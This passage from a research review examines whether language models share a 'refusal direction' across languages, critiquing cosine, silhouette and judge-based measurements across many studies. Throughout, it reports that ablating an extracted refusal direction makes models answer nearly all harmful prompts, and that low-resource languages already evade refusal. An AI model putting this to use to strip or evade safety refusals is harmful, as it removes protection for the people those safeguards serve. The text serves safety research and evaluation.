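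Choosing the best candidate direction also becomes unreliable, since the choice may rest on the replies to three or five prompts. The procedure picks the candidate that best suppresses refusal in its own language, yet ablating the Bashkir direction reduced the share of harmful Bashkir prompts that Qwen2.5-14B answered from 88% to 72%. So when a direction from such a language fails to transfer, we learn little about whether refusal works differently in that language, because the extraction may not have found a refusal direction at all.

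### What a high cosine shows

To compare directions between languages, Wang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each source language's chosen direction and every other language's difference in means, at every layer and template token. The similarity was consistently high at the layer and token where they had extracted the source direction. This is better than comparing only the chosen directions, because the target language's difference in means did not have to be selected to be included.

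We can interpret a cosine by comparing it with the cosines of random vectors. The cosine of two random vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is $1/64$, or about 0.016, and 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03. The cosine of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 is well outside this range, even though the directions are 84 degrees apart.

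This standard is too lenient because activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. If most of the variation lay in 50 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.14. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), which covers nine models and 30 languages, reports that activations tend to be less evenly spread in low-resource languages, at least in some layers. Chance similarity may therefore be highest in the languages where the universality claim is least certain. A better baseline would be the cosine between directions for unrelated concepts, or between directions computed after shuffling the harmful and harmless labels.

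Even a cosine far above chance does not show that two languages share a mechanism for refusal. Suppose the difference in means has four components: harmfulness, topic, refusal in language A and refusal in language B. The two languages give

$$r_A = (3, 4, 1, 0), \qquad r_B = (3, 4, 0, 1)$$

Their refusal components, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$, are perpendicular. But the dot product of the full vectors is $9 + 16 = 25$, and each has length $\sqrt{26}$, so their cosine is $25/26 \approx 0.96$. The cosine is high because the vectors share large components for harmfulness and topic.

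The extracted direction probably has a topic component, because the harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject. The harmful prompts cover topics such as breaking into a building or writing a computer virus, while the harmless ones cover topics such as writing a memorial speech or the benefits of college. PolyRefuse consists of translations, so this difference is the same in every language.

Ablation can reveal differences that the cosine does not. Removing the direction of $r_A$ from an activation equal to $r_B$ leaves approximately $(0.12, 0.15, -0.96, 1)$. The harmfulness and topic components are almost gone, but the component for refusal in language B is still 1. If the model refuses in language B whenever that component is high, it will still refuse. Since ablation did transfer in real models, whatever the languages share must affect refusal, though it may be only harmfulness.

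High cosines between languages also occur for concepts other than refusal. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared sentiment directions from single languages with a multilingual one. The cosines were between 0.98 and 1.00 in Gemma-3, and even for Javanese they were 0.94 in Qwen-3 and 0.97 in Llama-3.2. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the multilingual direction presumably draws on the same languages. Still, perhaps we should expect parallel directions for almost any concept that a multilingual model represents well.

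A low cosine can also mislead. Ivanova found that only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one in Qwen2.5-14B. The Bashkir and English directions had a cosine of about −0.01, which is what random vectors would give, though Bashkir's signal seems to lie in later layers than the one she compared. The Tajik direction was also nearly perpendicular to the English one, yet ablating it raised compliance with harmful prompts from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian.

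Plots are weaker evidence than cosines. Wang and colleagues plot harmful and harmless activations in two dimensions, with an arrow for each language's refusal direction, and the arrows look parallel. But according to a footnote, the arrows are "illustrative and not strictly drawn from centroids", so their angles are not measurements. Even exact arrows can look parallel in two dimensions when the full directions are not. For example, if we keep only the first two components of $r_A$ and $r_B$, both become $(3, 4)$.

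### What the silhouette score shows

The clustering score that Wang and colleagues use to measure the overlap between harmful and harmless prompts is the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the prompts in the other group. The score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

averaged over all prompts. It is close to 1 when harmful and harmless prompts form tight, distant clusters, and close to 0 when they overlap. If poor separation causes models to answer harmful prompts, compliance should rise as the score falls. The table gives the score and then the compliance rate:

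| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 / 1.9% | 0.389 / 9.6% | 0.306 / 0.4% |
| German | 0.218 / 3.5% | 0.241 / 13.5% | 0.288 / 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227 / 11.9% | 0.196 / 14.9% | 0.283 / 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241 / 10.0% | 0.214 / 21.0% | 0.276 / 4.5% |
| Korean | 0.253 / 29.2% | 0.223 / 23.4% | 0.287 / 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 / 82.9% | 0.288 / 74.0% | 0.230 / 56.6% |

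Gemma fits the explanation at the extremes, with the highest score in English and the lowest in Yoruba. Llama does not fit it, and the mismatch is not limited to Yoruba and German. Among the five languages other than English, compliance tends to rise with the score.

Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's high score to how close together the Yoruba prompts lie, which raises the score even though the two groups are not far apart. This is plausible, since *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* finds that activations in low-resource languages are more similar to one another in most layers. But a score that can be high when the groups are close together is a poor guide to refusal. Halving every distance leaves the score unchanged. For example, it is 0.2 both when $a = 4$ and $b = 5$ and when $a = 2$ and $b = 2.5$. If a model refuses only when an activation lies far enough along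 some direction, that halving could end its refusals.

The score also measures distance in all dimensions, including ones unrelated to refusal. Aziz and colleagues avoid this by projecting prompts onto a single direction and calculating how often a random harmful prompt lands further along it than a random harmless one. In most of their 23 languages this happens more than 85% of the time, including some in which the model refuses fewer than half of the harmful prompts. This measure is a better test of claim 1, but it does not track how often the model refuses either.

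Ivanova's scores for Qwen2.5-14B follow compliance more closely, falling from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. The explanation looks much better within this model, but it does not hold in a comparison with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, where Yoruba scores 0.288. The larger model separates harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts far less cleanly by this measure, yet it refuses more of the harmful ones.

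## Choosing the prompts: translations, matched pairs and locally written requests

A difference in means picks up every average difference between the harmful and the harmless prompts, and harm is only one of them. For language $\ell$, we can write

$$r_\ell = H_\ell + \left(K_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - K_\ell^{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

Here $H_\ell$ is what harm adds to the activations, including any refusal it causes, and each $K$ is the average contribution of everything else, such as topic, wording and length. Researchers want to compare $H_\ell$ between languages, but they can only measure $r_\ell$. The choice of prompts determines how much the bracketed term distorts the comparison.

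### Topic and style in PolyRefuse

In PolyRefuse, the bracket includes the differences in topic and style between the harmful collections and Alpaca, and translation copies it into every language. It is probably large. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, a different group from the one behind PolyRefuse, trained classifiers on final-layer activations to tell harmful collections from harmless ones. They then had GPT-4o turn each harmful prompt into a harmless one with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For AdvBench against Alpaca, the classifiers were right this often:

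| Test prompts | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmless rewrites with the same structure | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| The same rewrites, rephrased | 82.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |

The classifiers labeled about three-quarters of the harmless rewrites as malicious, but mostly stopped doing so once the sentences no longer had the form of AdvBench prompts. Accuracy was even lower on the harmless rewrites of MaliciousInstruct, at 11% to 22%. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original collections.

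*False Sense of Security* concludes that such classifiers learn superficial patterns instead of harm. It seems safer to conclude only that a classifier can separate these collections without detecting harm, since style alone separates them almost perfectly. The model may still represent harm somewhere. The difference in means is hardly less vulnerable to differences in style, because it includes every average difference between the collections, whether or not that difference helps to classify the prompts.

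*Do You CARE to Generalize?* tested the difference in means on harmful and harmless prompts written in two styles, either as direct requests or as requests disguised with role-play or hypotheticals. In the prompts used for extraction, 95% of the harmless ones were direct and 95% of the harmful ones were disguised. The resulting directions mostly captured style. In Gemma-2B, the direction classified 94.7% of new prompts correctly when they had the same mix of styles, 69.3% when the styles were balanced, and 44.0% when they were reversed. At layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 22.7%.

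Intervening along the Gemma direction still made the model strongly favor the opposite behavior, even on the reversed prompts. In Qwen, the intervention worked on the original mix but failed on the reversed one. A direction contaminated by style can therefore still control refusal, at least in some models, which is one reason to trust the ablation results on PolyRefuse more than its cosines. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also offers some reassurance. It rewrote prompts to change the type of refusal while keeping the topic, and the type of refusal that the new direction produced changed too.

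### Matched pairs

The obvious remedy is to pair every harmful prompt with a matching harmless one. *Minionese* uses GPT-5.4 to replace the harmful phrases in 385 AdvBench prompts with benign ones. Human reviewers checked that sentence structure and length stayed the same, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. Most of the bracketed term then cancels, because the two prompts share nearly all their wording.

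Matching has limits. The swapped words still differ in topic as well as harm, as "bomb" and "bread" do. Models still refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, so the pairs can't separate harmfulness from refusal. And if the translator garbles the harmful phrase, the pair loses its intended difference in harm.

*Minionese* compared languages by the smallest angle between their harmfulness subspaces, built from the weights of linear classifiers. The angle to English was 40 to 65 degrees for high-resource languages (cosines of 0.77 to 0.42) and 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource group, which included Yoruba and Zulu. Wang and colleagues had found consistently high cosines with PolyRefuse, and we would expect lower ones in *Minionese* if shared topic and style had inflated the PolyRefuse figures.

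However, the angle between the English and Spanish classifiers is hard to interpret on its own. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many different directions separate 770 prompts about equally well, so two classifiers trained on different halves of the English prompts might also be a large angle apart. That angle would be the right baseline.

The matched pairs also help test whether models detect harm in Yoruba. The accuracy of classifiers trained on these pairs fell toward chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu, while harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts in PolyRefuse separate fairly well. Some of that separation presumably comes from differences in topic and style.

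### What translation loses

PolyRefuse, *Minionese* and Ivanova's extension all depend on machine translation. The back-translation check by Wang and colleagues scored overlap of words and phrases as well as meaning. Yoruba scored lowest on meaning but higher than Korean and Thai on overlap (31 against 23 and 21), so how its translations compare with theirs depends on which score is used.

Back-translation can also hide errors. In the group's example about shaming overweight people, the English prompt is a command, but the German one is only an infinitive phrase, roughly "to start a campaign on social media". Gemma-2-9B refused it anyway. The Yoruba prompts have probably lost more in translation than the German ones.

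*Minionese* shows that the way prompts are translated can greatly change the refusal rate within a single language. Translating prompts from English into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again raised the share of harmful Korean prompts that Aya-Expanse-8B answered from 14% to 51%, and the share of harmful Hindi prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 15% to 48%. The paper suggests that the extra steps make the phrasing more natural and the harm harder to detect. It is at least as likely that they made some of the prompts harmless, which would also raise these figures because the paper counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack.

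Ivanova reviewed her translations by hand, relying on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native knowledge of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik. She trusts the Bashkir translations least and warns that no check can guarantee that a prompt is equally harmful to speakers of another language. The Bashkir direction also worked worst, which poor translation may partly explain.

Even a perfect translation of an English prompt set covers only the harms in the original. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, report that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated benchmarks inherit the harm structure of their English source, and instead defines 25 kinds of harm for each country from that country's institutions, platforms and laws. On PolyRefuse, "universal"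 therefore describes how models handle one English list of harms in 14 languages, which leaves out local harms such as a scam that exists only in Ghana.

Some newer datasets combine local content with checks on harm. *CultureGuard* (2025) adapts prompts to a culture before translating them, then compares the safety label of the original with that of the back-translation. This comparison detects when a prompt is no longer harmful, but not when it has only become less harmful. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) generates harmful and harmless variants from the same template in 60 languages and requires the harmful intent to remain after both translation and localization. The dataset is meant for safety training and evaluation, but a set like this would also suit extracting refusal directions.

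### Literal and localized requests in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) brought locally written requests into the study of refusal directions. Its dataset, LoDNA, extends Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline, to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers first corrected Google Translate's output into a literal translation. Native speakers on the team then rewrote each question the way people in their communities would ask it.

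The rewriting was sometimes light. In one published Swahili example, a request for help opening a fake bank account, the literal and localized versions differ only in the word for "fake", which is *bandia* in the literal version and *feki* in the localized one.

The group ran the prompts through Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and recorded the activation of the last input token. (A fourth model, AfriqueQwen-8B, appears only in plots and in a review of outputs, because it has no safety training.) At layer 16, they computed the English difference in means, $r_{\text{en}}$, and two for each target language, one with literal and one with localized harmful prompts. Their main measure is the retained component:

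$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

This is the cosine between the two vectors multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, $\lVert r_\ell\rVert / \lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert$. With literal prompts, the cosines and retained components were:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.07 / 2.1% | −0.15 / −7.4% | −0.04 / −1.2% |
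| Hausa | −0.02 / −0.6% | −0.03 / −1.6% | 0.03 / 1.0% |
| Swahili | −0.15 / −7.4% | 0.46 / 27.3% | −0.02 / −1.1% |
| Twi | 0.08 / 3.7% | 0.12 / 5.8% | 0.14 / 8.6% |

Eleven of the 12 pairs of language and model retain less than 10%, and six of those have negative values. Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm, at least in these languages.

The measure combines direction and length, and Swahili in Llama, the exception, differs from English in both. The squared length of the English vector is 17.32, so its length is about 4.16. The dot product of the two vectors is 4.73 and their cosine is 0.463, so the Swahili vector has length $4.73 / (0.463 \times 4.16) \approx 2.46$. It is therefore about 59% as long as the English vector and points about 62 degrees away from it. The retained component is the cosine times the ratio of lengths, $0.463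 \times 0.59 \approx 0.27$. If the two vectors had been parallel, it would still have been only 59%.

The same calculation for the other pairs gives ratios between 0.28 and 0.60. With vectors this short, perfect alignment would have given between 28% and 60%, so "less than 10%" is better compared with that range than with 100%. The cosine is a better measure of claim 2, that the directions are parallel, and it is also close to zero in most pairs.

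### Safe prompts from different sources

Whether those cosines reflect harm depends on the safe prompts. According to the paper's appendix, the English ones come from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a parallel English-Twi corpus, the Amharic ones from an Amharic version of the Aya instruction dataset, and the Hausa and Swahili ones from Aya itself. These prompts are not translations of one another, so $K^{\text{harmless}}$ in the formula at the start of this section differs between English and every other language for reasons unrelated to harm.

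This could produce the low cosines by itself. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector tracks harm and the second tracks how much a text reads like a question. Let harm add exactly $(3, 0)$ in both languages. If the harmful English prompts are more question-like than the safe ones, the bracket might be $(0, 4)$. If the safe prompts in the other language are mostly questions, it might be $(0, -3)$. Then

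$$r_{\text{en}} = (3, 4), \qquad r_\ell = (3, -3), \qquad \cos = \frac{9 - 12}{5 \times 4.24} \approx -0.14$$

This is close to what the group measured for Amharic in Llama, even though the two languages in the example represent harm identically. Differences in topic and style can raise cosines when they are shared, as in PolyRefuse, and can lower cosines when they are not, as here.

The English reference also changes between comparisons. The squared length of Qwen's English vector is 325 in the comparison with Swahili and 234 in the one with Twi. They would be equal if both comparisons had used the same English prompts.

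Some evidence suggests that the mismatch matters. Using parallel prompts and the same Llama and Qwen models, Aziz and colleagues found that a direction extracted from high-resource languages separates harmful from harmless prompts well above chance, even in Swahili and Amharic. But parallel prompts don't guarantee high cosine similarity between directions. Ivanova's safe prompts were translations of one another, and her Bashkir direction was still nearly perpendicular to the English one.

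The Swahili result in Llama is harder to explain by the choice of safe prompts. The Hausa safe prompts came from the same source, yet Hausa shows no alignment in any model, and Swahili shows none in the other two models. Native speakers who reviewed the outputs also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. In *TukaBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with culturally grounded prompts in African languages, explicit refusal was also strongest in Swahili. Llama may have learned something in Swahili that it did not learn in Hausa.

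### Comparing literal with localized prompts

Within each language, the literal and localized vectors had cosines between 0.95 and 0.996. Oppong and colleagues infer that models encode the harmful concepts in both versions without passing them on to the safety mechanism. But both vectors subtract the same safe average, which can push their cosine up. If both have length $L$, and the literal and localized averages lie a distance $g$ apart, then

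$$\cos = 1 - \frac{g^2}{2L^2}$$

A cosine of 0.95 means that $g$ is about 32% of $L$, and 0.996 means about 9%. The safe prompts affect $L$ but not $g$, so choosing safe prompts twice as far away would raise 0.95 to nearly 0.99 without changing any harmful prompts. The high cosines show that the two versions of the harmful prompts are closer to each other than to unrelated text, which is unsurprising when some of them differ by one word.

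It is better to compare how far each version lies along the English direction, because subtracting one retained component from the other cancels the target language's safe average. In all three models, localizing the prompts lowers the retained component by 2 to 3 percentage points in Hausa and by 1 to 2 in Twi. In Swahili and Amharic, the change is smaller and has no consistent sign. Local wording may therefore weaken the signal somewhat in Hausa and Twi, but the effect is small compared with the differences between models.

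### Hidden states without refusals

The framework measures activations, and the group acknowledges that its evidence is correlational. To connect this evidence to behavior, they calculated the probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusal phrases. The average was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localized ones. These figures are hard to interpret without the same probability for English prompts, and they exclude refusals in unexpected words or languages. Qwen answered one Twi prompt in French, saying that the question seemed to be in Wolof.

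The probability of a refusal phrase also doesn't track the geometry. Hausa has some of the weakest alignment with English, but its probability is almost 4%, compared with about 0.2% in the other three languages. Localizing the Hausa prompts moved them back along the English direction but made refusal phrases slightly more likely.

The study gives reason for caution about claim 1, that harmful and harmless prompts separate along the same direction in every language, but it does not refute it. In half of the pairs, the average harmful prompt lay no further along the English direction than the average safe prompt. This matters to anyone using that direction to monitor requests in Hausa or Amharic, because real safe requests won't be translations of Alpaca either. But the result does not show that the model represents harm differently in those languages. Testing that would require harmless counterparts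 to the LoDNA prompts, written by the same native speakers.

The low cosines count against claim 2 in these four languages, though the same reservation about the safe prompts applies. They do not contradict the title of Wang and colleagues' study, which covers only safety-aligned languages. Oppong and colleagues note that models of this size have had no explicit safety training in African languages.

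The study has no evidence for claim 3 because the group never ablated anything, and low cosines are a poor substitute for ablation. In Ivanova's experiment, ablating the English direction raised the share of harmful Bashkir prompts the model answered from 88% to 98%, even though the two languages' directions were almost perpendicular.

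## Scoring refusal, and languages in which the model already complies

To interpret the rise in compliance from 88% to 98% in Bashkir, we need to know whether the scoring method can recognize refusals in that language and how many refusals there were for ablation to remove.

### From the first token to the whole reply

The refusal score that Wang and colleagues use to filter prompts and choose directions is based only on how a reply begins, so its accuracy depends on the list of refusal tokens. Most of these are ordinary words, such as "Es" and "Ich" in German and "Mo" ("I") in Yoruba for Qwen2.5-7B. "Ich" begins "Ich kann dir dabei nicht helfen" ("I can't help you with that"), but it also begins "Ich empfehle" ("I recommend"). For Llama-3.1-8B, the Thai token is only the first letter of a word for "I". The score also misses refusals that open with an unexpected word or in another language.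 A direction that lowers this score may therefore make a common opening word less likely without making the model refuse less.

The published compliance rates are based on whole replies. Wang and colleagues and Ivanova both translate each reply into English and classify it with WildGuard, so a translation error can change the label.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured how often translation changes whether a reply is judged harmful. GPT-4o labeled each reply as harmful or not, once in the original language and once after machine translation into English. The two labels agreed for 94.7% of the replies to Haitian Creole requests but only 72.4% of those to Igbo requests. In Igbo, 31 replies went from safe to harmful after translation, and 14 went from harmful to safe. A second translation system did not resolve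 the disagreement, since the labels for the two English versions matched only 72.6% of the time. These labels measure harm rather than refusal, and a stock refusal phrase probably survives translation better than the details of a harmful answer. Still, a bias like the one in Igbo would make models look less safe in low-resource languages than they are.

The alternative is a model judge, a general-purpose language model that reads the reply in its original language and labels it according to written instructions. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) used this method because, in preliminary experiments, GPT-4o judged replies more accurately without translation. That study covered languages such as Korean, Telugu and Bengali. For a language like Bashkir, the judge may be no better at interpreting the reply than the translator is.

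### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Models often produce text in low-resource languages that is garbled, off topic or evasive, and a scorer with only two labels must still assign one of them. Aziz and colleagues instruct their judge to count a low-quality, irrelevant or garbled reply as compliance unless it clearly refuses. Studies that score harm tend to count a garbled reply as safe, because it usually contains nothing harmful. The same reply can therefore make a model look unsafe in one study and safe in another.

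Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* shows how large this category can be. When given harmful prompts that mixed several languages, the small multilingual model Tiny Aya Global refused 66% of them, gave confused replies to 30%, and gave clearly unsafe replies to 4%. A safe-or-unsafe score would have rated the model 96% safe, while counting everything except refusals as compliance would have given a compliance rate of 34%.

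Nawal and colleagues found something similar when they required four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Of the non-harmful replies they audited, 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either cited language difficulties or failed to carry out the task.

In an ablation experiment, this problem can make damage to the model look like success. If removing a direction leaves a model unable to write coherent Tajik, its refusals disappear and its compliance rate rises. Measuring harmful content separately guards against this. For Belarusian, Ivanova reports that ablating the English direction raised compliance from 24% to 99% and attack success, which presumably counts only harmful answers, from 16% to 91%. The model therefore did answer the requests. But the figures from before ablation imply that about a third of the replies counted as compliance were not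 successful attacks.

A third label, for unusable replies, also helps. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of four models in English and Indian languages, the judge can use such a label. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, rates safety and linguistic quality separately and does not credit a model with safe behavior when it avoids harm only by being incoherent.

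### How well judges agree with people

Aziz and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human labels for 600 replies. These came from three models and six low-resource languages, half of them to harmful prompts and half to harmless ones:

| | Judge: refusal | Judge: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human: refusal | 114 | 13 |
| Human: not a refusal | 32 | 441 |

The judge and the human labels agreed on 555 replies, or 92.5%. That figure flatters the judge somewhat, because most replies are not refusals and two careless labelers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The judge called 24.3% of the replies refusals and the annotators 21.2%, so chance agreement would be

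$$0.243 \times 0.212 + 0.757 \times 0.788 \approx 0.648$$

and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.925 - 0.648}{1 - 0.648} \approx 0.787$$

This is good agreement, but the judge wrongly found a refusal 32 times and missed one only 13 times, so it overstates the refusal rate by about three percentage points in this sample. Agreement ranged from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili, with Yoruba at 91%. The annotators also read machine translations alongside the original replies, so translation errors could have misled them.

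In other audits, agreement varies more between languages. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, kappa between the judge and native speakers was 0.85 to 0.91 in most of the Indian languages but 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.64 for GPT-4o across 12 languages, though its judge had to choose between four labels. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concludes that model judges still need human oversight, especially where the harm is subtle.

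Refusal seems easier to judge than harm. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared two judges' labels with human labels on 185 replies to prompts that combined English, Chinese and Spanish. The judges matched the human refusal label on 182 and 183 replies, and the human label for unsafe compliance on 178 and 177. All three are high-resource languages, so the result is little evidence of how well the judges would do in Yoruba or Bashkir.

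### The gap between languages depends on the judge

Average agreement can be high even when errors in one language are large. Aziz and colleagues rescored the same replies with two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused, according to each scorer. The WildGuard figures are from Wang and colleagues, who generated their own replies to the PolyRefuse prompts.

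| Language | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard, after translation | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7% | 93.0% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| German | 81.3% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Thai | 71.3% | 76.2% | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Japanese | 57.0% | 65.0% | 75.0% | 95.3% |
| Korean | 50.5% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 95.6% |

The gap between English and Korean is 42 percentage points when scored by GPT-4o-mini, 27 by WildGuard and less than 2 by PolyGuard. Perhaps Llama often responds in Korean with a warning followed by some general information, which is compliance under GPT-4o-mini's instructions but is classified as refusal by PolyGuard. The human audit did not include Korean, so it can't settle which is right. Until someone reads the replies, it is unclear how much of Llama's apparent weakness in Korean needs to be explained by its activations.

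In Yoruba the disagreement is reversed, with GPT-4o-mini counting more refusals than WildGuard. GPT-4o-mini labeled 67% of Gemma-2-9B's responses to harmful prompts as refusals and 44% of Qwen2.5-7B's, while WildGuard labeled 43% and 26%. So we can't correct for the choice of judge by adding the same amount to the refusal rate in every language.

### Why harmless prompts need scoring too

Even a perfectly accurate refusal rate for harmful prompts does not show that a model refuses because they are harmful. For that, we need the harmless refusal rate. Aziz and colleagues report both, here with the harmful rate first:

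| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% / 0.4% | 97.9% / 2.0% | 92.7% / 0.4% |
| Swahili | 22.9% / 9.0% | 86.2% / 1.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% |
| Amharic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 72.7% / 14.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% / 39.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% | 20.8% / 9.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B refuses harmless Yoruba prompts almost as often as harmful ones, even though Yoruba is its safest language among the study's six low-resource ones when only harmful prompts are scored. The difference is 3.7 percentage points, and with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 10 points. Qwen may hardly distinguish harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba when it decides whether to refuse. Many of these refusals may just be statements that it did not understand the prompt.

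If ablating the English direction makes Qwen answer more harmful Yoruba prompts, the ablation may have removed a response to harm or a tendency to refuse any prompt the model finds confusing. Scoring harmless prompts before and after ablation would help distinguish these two explanations, but Wang et al. and Ivanova score only harmful ones.

It also affects extraction. In the simple model used earlier, the difference in means for Qwen in Yoruba would be $H + 0.04R$, which contains almost no refusal. Discarding harmful prompts with a negative refusal score turns it into $H + 0.60R$, not $H + R$, because the model also refuses 40% of the harmless prompts.

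If a test of adding the refusal direction scores only harmful prompts, a failure can look like a success. When Aziz and colleagues applied AdaSteer, an existing steering method, to Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 4.4% to 71.9%, but refusal of harmless prompts also rose, from 5.4% to 81.6%.

The choice of judge also affects measured refusal rates. When Qwen3Guard replaces GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on Burmese prompts rises only from 29.5% to 31.8% for harmful prompts but from 8.4% to 26.8% for harmless ones, so the model appears much less able to distinguish the two.

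### Ivanova's test in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three new languages to see whether the failure of the Yoruba direction was specific to Yoruba. Belarusian is a Slavic language close to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language with many Russian loanwords, and Tajik is a variety of Persian written in Cyrillic. Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1 of the 0-to-5 resource scale, below Yoruba. Belarusian is in class 3, the same as Thai, so it adds less evidence about low-resource languages.

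Before any intervention, the model answered 4.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova calls English safety-aligned, Belarusian partially aligned and the other three strongly misaligned. She justifies the partially aligned category in part by how similarly Belarusian and English behave in the transfer experiments. Her finding that directions from partially aligned languages transfer well therefore follows partly from how she defined the category.

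She then extracted a direction from English and from each of the new languages, and ablated each one while the model answered harmful prompts in all four. The table shows the resulting compliance rates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Source of direction | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
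| English | 99.8% [99.5, 100] | 99.8% [99.5, 100] | 97.7% [96.5, 98.8] | 99.1% [98.3, 99.8] |
| Belarusian | 93.2% [91.1, 95.1] | 95.5% [93.7, 97.0] | 89.5% [86.9, 92.1] | 96.5% [94.9, 97.9] |
| Bashkir | 5.9% [4.2, 8.1] | 43.9% [39.9, 48.3] | 72.2% [68.4, 76.1] | 84.6% [81.6, 87.8] |
| Tajik | 33.2% [29.6, 37.2] | 71.9% [68.2, 75.5] | 88.6% [86.0, 91.3] | 92.0% [89.9, 94.1] |

Raw compliance rates are misleading when the model already complies without intervention. The model answered 92.0% of the Tajik prompts both before and after intervening with the Tajik direction, so the direction had no net effect in Tajik. The lower compliance rate after the same intervention in English, 33.2%, therefore does not show that the direction works better in Tajik.

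### The share of headroom closed

To correct for this, Ivanova divides the change in compliance by the headroom, the largest increase that was possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 1 means ablation removed every refusal, 0 means it did not change the number of refusals, and a negative value means the model refused more often after ablation.

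Take the Tajik direction on Belarusian prompts. Compliance rose from 24.7% to 71.9%, so

$$\Delta = \frac{0.719 - 0.247}{1 - 0.247} = \frac{0.472}{0.753} \approx 0.63$$

With 572 test prompts per language, we can also convert the percentages into numbers of prompts. The next table gives the share of headroom closed, followed by the net change in the number of prompts the model answered:

| Source of direction | English (headroom 544) | Belarusian (headroom 431) | Bashkir (headroom 69) | Tajik (headroom 46) |
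|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 (+543) | 1.00 (+430) | 0.81 (+56) | 0.89 (+41) |
| Belarusian | 0.93 (+505) | 0.94 (+405) | 0.13 (+9) | 0.57 (+26) |
| Bashkir | 0.01 (+6) | 0.26 (+110) | −1.30 (−90) | −0.91 (−42) |
| Tajik | 0.30 (+162) | 0.63 (+270) | 0.06 (+4) | 0.00 (0) |

The English direction passes this test in every language. It removed most of the few refusals that remained in Bashkir and Tajik, which supports the English-centric version of claim 3 in languages with even less text than Yoruba.

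### Do the Bashkir and Tajik directions work on any target?

Ivanova's own figures contradict her conclusion that, after correcting for ceiling effects, directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal on any target. The Tajik direction removed 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% of those in English. Both results are far outside sampling error, since the interval for Belarusian starts at 68% compliance and the baseline was 25%. Even the Bashkir direction, which had almost no effect in English, removed about a quarter of the refusals in Belarusian.

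The model refused most harmful prompts in English and Belarusian. Ceiling effects are a problem where the model already complies, so they can't explain these results, and correcting for them changes little.

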